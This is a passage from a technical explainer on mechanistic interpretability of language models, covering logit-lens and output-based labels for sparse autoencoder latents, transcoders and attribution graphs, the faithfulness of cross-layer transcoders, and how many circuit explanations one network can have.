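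Researchers could instead add the direction at a strength that occurs on ordinary text and measure the result before the model writes anything. The hypotheses then predict different things:

| Quantity measured | If the latent promotes the name | If later layers look up facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Golden" as the next word | Rises | May hardly change |
| Later latents for San Francisco and fog | Stay the same | Rise |
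| Probability of "San Francisco" after "The nearest city is" | Hardly changes | Rises |

The second row matters most because it concerns a step between the latent and the output. If the later latents rose, the first hypothesis would be wrong or at least incomplete, since one latent can do both jobs. If they stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers might look up facts in a form that no latent in the dictionary captures, or the prompt might give them no reason to look anything up. The test is therefore limited by how well the researchers know which later components read the direction.

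## Tracing what writes and reads a direction

A latent's decoder direction $d$ can affect the model's output in two ways. The direct effect comes from what the latent adds to the residual stream along $d$, which stays there until the model turns the stream into a score for each token. The indirect effect comes from later heads and neurons that read the direction and change what they write in response.

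The direct effect of $d$ is easy to calculate. A transformer ends by multiplying the final stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, to get the tokens' scores, or logits. If we ignore the model's final rescaling step, the direct effect of $d$ is $W_U d$, and the tokens with the highest values are the ones that $d$ promotes. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying $W_U$ to the stream at earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. Bloom and Lin later applied it to decoder directions, and Arad and colleagues used it to make their lists of promoted tokens.

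This takes one matrix multiplication and no text, but the result can be hard to interpret. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" above "insect". But every sense of "bug" shares one row of $W_U$, so the score doesn't separate software faults from animals. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network, and that it works poorly on several models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. Those tests used whole activation vectors, but a single direction has the same problem, because an early layer may write in a form that the unembedding can't read.

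### A direction with no direct effect

Even a perfect reading of $W_U d$ leaves out the indirect effect, which can be the whole effect. Suppose the stream has three entries. The first is 1 if the text has implied Texas, so the Texas latent has $d = (1, 0, 0)$. The second is 1 if the text asks for a capital, and the third starts at 0. The row of $W_U$ for "Austin" is $(0, 0, 3)$, and every other row is zero. Then $W_U d$ is zero for every token, so the logit lens shows no effect.

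Now let a neuron in a later layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ and add twice its output to the third entry.

| $h_1$ (Texas) | $h_2$ (capital) | Neuron | Third entry | Logit of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the text calls for a capital city, adding $d$ raises the logit of "Austin" from 0 to 6. If only one other token competes with it, the probability of "Austin" rises from 50% to 99.8%. Adding $d$ changes nothing when the text doesn't call for a capital. The indirect effect depends on what else is in the stream, so we can't write it as a fixed list of tokens.

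Real latents seem to behave similarly. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few SAE latents have one consistent downstream effect. Latents tied to static information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, but these usually spread over several directions. Latents associated with context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects.

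### Labels from outputs and from weights

If inputs and outputs can differ this much, a label should probably cover both. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual labels, based on the passages that activate a latent most, with two kinds of label based on outputs. The first kind used the 50 tokens at each end of the logit-lens ranking. For the second, they amplified the latent on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. This also detects indirect effects, but only those that occur on the random prompts. In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote the label from the evidence.

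They then tested the labels against both the latent's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the latent and sentences that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the latent more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the latent, then did the same for each of two random latents. A judge had to pick the text that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the usual labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from the logit lens and 55% for labels from amplification. The usual labels generally did better on the input test. Labels based on both input and output evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on Gemma 2.

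These gains are modest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. The individual cases are more informative. One latent was active on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, the input and output labels suggest that the latent promotes "war" in business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Neither label would convey this alone. The team also compared input labels with logit-lens labels by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output label was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to describe what activates each latent and what the latent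 promotes. The two meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the latents they could describe reliably.

Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a latent. Some latents look dead because no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens that such latents promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead latents they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

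Liu and Deng derive their interpretations from the weights alone. They multiply a latent's encoder pattern by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens would tend to activate it, and they apply the logit lens to its decoder direction $d$. They also measure how $d$ would affect attention in the next layer. An attention head computes a query and a key for each position, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. Multiplying $d$ by the head's query and key matrices shows whether the latent changes what a position attends to or how much attention it receives.

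In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last, while the share with a coherent group of input tokens fell from a high level to almost zero. These percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the trend across layers held when they varied them. This trend fits the earlier finding that few latents both respond to and promote the same words.

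For the attention roles, they removed latents identified from the weights and compared the effect with that of removing other latents active at the same position. Removing a latent identified as affecting queries typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing one of the others. For keys, the change was typically at least 9 times as large. This is good evidence that some latents steer attention even if they don't match any token. But the method covers only attention, and only one layer ahead, so it would miss the Texas latent in the example above, which acts through a neuron.

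*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also includes effects that pass through later modules. This gives coherent lists of tokens for latents that the logit lens leaves uninterpretable. The paper proposes that this happens because later modules read latents through subspaces that differ from layer to layer. Such a method could connect the Texas latent with "Austin". But a list of tokens gives only the two ends of the path, and an explanation also needs the steps in between.

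### Transcoders

To trace those steps, we want to know how strongly one latent influences another in a later layer. This is difficult with SAEs because of the MLPs in between. The first latent's direction reaches thousands of neurons, and whether each neuron passes on a change in that latent depends on all the other active latents. In the example above, the link from the Texas latent to the third entry has a strength of 2 if the text asks for a capital and 0 if it doesn't.

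A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Each of its latents reads an encoder direction, writes a decoder direction, and replaces part of the work of many neurons. When transcoders replace the MLPs, one latent can affect a later one only through addition in the residual stream and through attention heads. For example, if a latent writes $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a later one reads $(1, 0.5)$, the dot product is 1, so an activation of 2 in the first latent adds 2 to the second latent's input. The second latent sums such contributions and then applies its own threshold.

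Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training makes each $\hat y^\ell$ close to the real MLP output while keeping few latents active. Ordinary transcoders often contain chains of near-identical latents that pass the same information from layer to layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can merge a chain into one latent. On one prompt about capitals, merging cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Merging can also hide steps that the model takes.

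Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. This is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so researchers adjust the replacement to each prompt. They run the original model, record how far each MLP output differs from the transcoder's prediction, and add that error back in. They also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention patterns (how much each position attends to every other) at their values from that run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

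### Building and testing an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this adjusted model influenced one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The input to a latent is the sum of its incoming edges.

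Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If one latent supplies 60% of the input to a second, and the second supplies 50% of the input to the output token, that path has a strength of 0.3. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $\bar A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

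$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about 90% of the nodes, and then keeps the most important edges among those that remain. People then group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because no automated method worked well enough.

A graph built this way is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing latents in that model. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because the team holds attention patterns fixed during the test, so a direct link between two latents is almost certain to show up when they change the first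 one. The test is informative mainly about whether the predicted effects continue through further steps. In a broader test, changing one latent had similar effects in the adjusted replacement and the original model one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example is the Dallas question described earlier, which the model might have answered by working out the state first or by using a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin.

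The graph contains evidence of both multi-step reasoning and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the multi-step reasoning, "Dallas" latents promote "Texas" latents, which promote latents that make the model say "Austin". On a second path, latents for the word "capital" promote latents for saying the name of a capital, which also promote "Austin".

The team then suppressed each group of latents in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals. These selective effects are stronger evidence for the graph than a wrong answer alone, because they match its separate paths.

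The swap that produced "Sacramento" used California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. The researchers also tried replacing Texas with places that are not US states, and some of these swaps needed a much stronger intervention. The mechanism that maps a state to its capital may therefore be somewhat specific to states.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, and tests Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same question. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93%. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%. Many other groups with labels about other states hardly affected the answer. These results suggest that a second model also represents the state separately from the request for a capital, though they don't show that the two models combine them in the same way.

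Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They write that even in these examples, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Attention, errors and silent latents

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there, which is sometimes the main thing we want to know. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the likely reason the model attended to that word, which is that it followed an earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that responds to tokens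 following "(b)" but didn't show how the model had selected 1945.

In principle one can divide attention among latents as well. If the stream at one position is a sum of latents $i$, and at another a sum of latents $j$, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, (W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$$

But with 100 active latents at each position, this gives 10,000 pairs for each head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match, and divides the attention score among them. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object that this extension doesn't identify operations that several heads carry out together.

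A trace also stops at error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher may need to know what suppressed those latents.

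### Influence on one input and the function between nodes

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a complete attribution graph, with all these problems fixed, would not explain the computation. In their view, a full explanation is an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. One should be able to write it as a computational graph, which gives the function linking each node to the nodes before it. An attribution graph gives only the strength of each influence for one input, so nobody can calculate the model's output from it without going back to the model.

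Let $t$ and $c$ be the activations of "Texas" and "capital", both equal to 1 on the Dallas prompt. A common way to measure influence is to multiply each activation by the slope of the output at that point. Three different functions then give identical results on this prompt:

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Influence of $t$ and $c$ at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
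| $\mathrm{ReLU}(t+c-1)$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $t\,c$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $(t^2+c^2)/2$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The third function would promote "Austin" whenever Texas came up, even if the prompt didn't ask for a capital. An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt would not distinguish it from the other two.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that slopes can be a poor measure of the influence itself. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and a latent adds 7 to the score of the first. The head then gives that position 99.9% of its attention. The slope there is so small that the latent's measured influence on this share is only 0.006, even though removing the latent would cut the share to 50%. Graphs with frozen attention avoid this error only because they don't trace influence on attention scores.

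Transcoders do seem to specify functions, but those of a replacement model, which often predicts a different token from the original. Each latent takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so anyone with the transcoder's weights and the original attention layers can run the replacement model on a new prompt. The version that matches the original exactly does so only by using errors and attention patterns from a run of the original on the same prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues moved from a prompt about Dallas to one about Oakland, they had to repeat the analysis because they could not calculate the new graph from the old one.

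The weights between transcoder latents don't depend on the prompt, so they could offer a more general account, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret outside narrow areas such as arithmetic. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Scaling each weight by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these spurious links. It can also remove real ones, because if one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together.

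The argument also applies to the graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues make with their own method, so they call their explanations incomplete. They still consider attribution graphs useful for showing how information flows. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reach a similar view in a joint review of attribution graphs. They describe the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A trace can show how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. The reviewers suggest that future methods could merge the graphs from many related prompts.

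## When different algorithms fit the same evidence

A transcoder specifies a function for each layer it replaces, so it is closer to an explanation than a label is, but the function may not be the one the layer computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, contrasts transcoders with SAEs. An SAE models representation, so if its latents are understandable and reconstruct the activations well, they are a valid way to see what the activations contain, even if they later prove awkward for studying the computation. A transcoder models computation, so it can mislead people in a way that an SAE does not. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, and the sorted list doesn't show which one produced it. Similarly, a transcoder may match a layer's outputs on ordinary text by taking different steps, and those steps may give different results on unusual text.

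Olah's concern is therefore whether transcoders are mechanistically faithful.

### A latent for one data point

The "model" in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovers the pairs of neurons almost perfectly.

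Olah then made one particular input, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots]$, account for 5% of the data. The model treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input $p$, $p^\top x$ is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and writes the correct answer. If only one of the three entries is 1, $p^\top x$ is 1 and the latent is inactive. The latents for the three separate entries have shifted to be inactive on $p$. The transcoder therefore uses one active latent for $p$ instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

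To see the error, raise the first entry of $p$ from 1 to 1.1. The model returns $[1.1, 1, 1, 0, \dots]$, but the transcoder returns $[1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, \dots]$, because its one active latent writes to all three entries together. The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each input, records this difference. For the first three entries at $p$, it is

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

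Whether such latents form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Real models very likely memorise some of their training data, and a latent for a memorised passage would be faithful. But the same latent could appear in a transcoder even if the model had memorised nothing.

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective. Computing whole Jacobians would be too expensive, but one can multiply both by a random vector $v$ and penalise

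$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert_2^2,$$

which on average gives the same result up to a constant. In the example, this removed the latent for $p$ and left some of the other latents slightly rotated.

Jacobian matching has limits. A transcoder can reduce the penalty by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and nine small, unrelated ones, and a transcoder that copied all ten would be harder to understand. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The example's arithmetic is sound, but we can't infer from it how often real transcoders go wrong in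 this way.

Jacobians provide some evidence. Cosine similarity measures how well two of them agree, and it is 0.58 for the two matrices above. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaced in Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of that similarity came from latents that closely resembled single neurons of the MLP. The other latents alone reached only about 0.05, and fewer of them reappeared when the team retrained the transcoder with a new seed.

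Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 directions. But in late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, so sparsity doesn't explain all of the mismatch. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that faithfulness measured this way seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They also describe transcoders that broke addition into latents for single facts, such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5", and so missed structure that the model probably uses.

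### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder's algorithm can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the true residual stream after every layer with a single nonlinearity. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because it can calculate a late layer's output directly from latents in an early layer.

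Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what happens when the right answer is known. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

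If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer ones. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final result directly. The other four detected that a pair was equal and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. An ordinary transcoder, trained for comparison, was just as accurate but used a second-layer latent, which took $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input, as the real neuron does.

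The cross-layer version is a lookup table, so a researcher who traced it would conclude that the answer does not depend on the intermediate values. In the real network, if the second-layer neuron is removed, no other component writes the answer.

The two algorithms can also disagree on inputs outside the training data. One way to write a one-step table for the final answer is to add up four units, one for each choice of signs, of the form

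$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3).$$

| $a-b$ | $c-d$ | Two-step network | One-step table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows cover the training inputs, up to changes of sign and swapping the pairs. In the last row, $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1.5$, so $e$ is 2 and the network outputs 1 even though $c$ and $d$ are equal, while the table gives 0.

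Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. Activating another latent adds more to the penalty than letting an active latent write to more layers. If the transcoder only limits the number of active latents, the extra writing is not penalised at all. Other designs penalise the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined together. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then incurs a penalty of $\sqrt 4 = 2$, whereas four separate latents that each write one of these vectors would incur a total of 4. Because the penalty applies only to active latents, it can favour a one-step approximation of a deep computation over the real steps, even though the approximation usually needs many more units. A lookup table can be enormous as long as few of its entries are active at a time.

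Merging layers is right when they build the same feature together and none uses another's result. To distinguish this from a multi-step computation, Lange and colleagues suggest breaking the link between the layers. If the behaviour survives, the layers were only adding to the same feature.

Evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true algorithms. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers. In graphs made with single-layer transcoders, the contribution grew roughly evenly with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because it used existing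 transcoders that different teams had trained.

The two tools can support opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" at the right place in a list of verbs. In the single-layer graph, latents for words related to selling combined with latents that promote present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents and looked like pure memorisation. Turning the verb latents down in the real model made it write "selling", and they had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they aren't specific to the memorised text. This favours the single-layer account, but Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma might use a lookup table here and that the intermediate structure might be an artefact of the single-layer transcoders.

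One possible fix is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers adds 4 to the penalty. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

Another reader took faithfulness to mean predicting behaviour on new inputs, so he wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the network differ. The reply was that faithfulness requires more than that. Two models could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every input, but a circuit for one would still be wrong about the other. The reader answered that he cared about unfaithful circuits only when they led to wrong predictions. The disagreement is smaller than it seems if predictions include the effects of interventions. Damaging the step that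 carries a digit would disrupt school multiplication but could not have the same effect on a model with no such step. The difference therefore matters to someone who plans to edit the model, even if someone who only wants to know its answers could ignore it.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Lange and colleagues knew which explanation was right because they had built the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a trained network pass the usual tests. Their network, trained to compute XOR, had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was small enough to examine exhaustively.

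They first enumerated the network's circuits, the parts that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activation. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

A simple case shows how one neuron can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ on inputs of 0 and 1.

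| $a$ | $b$ | Activation | "True" above 0.5 | "True" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate if its threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if its threshold is 1.5. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so if two neurons in the layer compute this same sum and later neurons read both, either one could be the OR gate and the other the AND gate. Méloux and colleagues would count these two assignments as incompatible explanations because they put the same gates in different places, though the difference seems to matter little.

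Some of their explanations use different algorithms. The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions, patching the activations assigned to one of the algorithm's variables and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested two of 56 candidate XOR formulas and found 159 perfect matches between a formula's variables and sets of neurons, including some for each formula.

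As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, leaving out networks with none. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so these counts can't be extrapolated to them. But a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

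### When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

The interchange test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if the network's states can be mapped to the values of the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part of the network. The usual definition is all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to express that an explanation is partly right.

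A more basic difficulty is deciding which maps to allow between a model's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider models that complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Researchers usually look for such a variable with a linear map, which means looking for directions in the activations. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the first-named person is the giver should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

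But the definition doesn't require linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without that requirement, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer's activations must preserve all the information about the input, and for every possible answer, each layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

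Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can compute from them what the algorithm would output after any interchange, then produce activations that make the network output the same thing. The map is then computing the algorithm, and the network need not carry out its steps.

This also happens in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the name algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and closely to small trained models that had never learned it. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on trained models, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability. Linear maps therefore seem more trustworthy, but using only linear maps assumes that models represent the relevant variables linearly, which is false for some variables. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear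 representation dilemma, and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Successful interchange tests can still be meaningful despite this result. The flexible map had low accuracy on names it had not been fitted to. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Testing on new names would therefore expose at least some of the false matches.

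### Whether there has to be one right explanation

In larger models, different circuits need not imply different algorithms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again and has to predict "D". Circuits found with common tokens contained different connections from circuits found with rare ones, but circuits from one frequency group worked about as well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of similar frequency also gave different circuits. These results suggest that the model copies rare and common tokens in the same way, and that the search method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. As a check,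 the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that differed both in their parts and in what they did, so these circuits are not interchangeable.

Even at the level of individual neurons, different sets can have the same effect on a model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Inserting the activations that 12 neurons had on a question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with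 no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects were close to additive, so the answer may change whenever enough small contributions add up, whichever neurons they come from. "These four neurons make the model say Simba" could then be true of several sets of four without contradiction. This would not show that each set contains its own mechanism for finding Simba.

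Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism hold that several explanations of the same thing can be valid, usually because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues ruled out these reasons by holding the question and the method fixed. They also draw a comparison with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. On a pragmatic view, any explanation that lets people predict and control behaviour is good enough. People who want to understand the network itself may find this unsatisfying, since the explanations give conflicting accounts of how it works.

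Simplicity is not enough to identify the right algorithm. In the XOR experiments, more than one explanation remained even when the sparsest circuits were preferred, and in Lange's network the sparsity penalty favoured the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and include a justification for anything left out.

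How much uniqueness to demand depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. If two neurons compute the same sum, calling one OR and the other AND adds nothing that could be true or false of the network, so there is no reason to insist on one answer. But the weights do determine whether the second layer of Lange's network uses the results of the first.

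## Two cases in which the computation was worked out

Researchers have worked out much of the computation in a few trained networks, including a small transformer that adds numbers and a commercial language model that decides where to end a line. In both cases, they still had much to explain after finding the features.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, where $p = 12$, 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to do this for $p = 113$. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the model learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

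The network receives each number as a separate token, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. But its embedding matrix, which gives each token its initial vector, arranges the numbers in circles. It places $a$ at $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$, where the frequency $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, and it does this for five important frequencies at once. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network then adds the two angles using the identity

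$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos ka\cos kb - \sin ka\sin kb$$

and a similar one for the sine. It gives each possible answer $c$ a logit made up of terms of the form

$$\cos(k(a+b-c)) = \cos(k(a+b))\cos kc + \sin(k(a+b))\sin kc.$$

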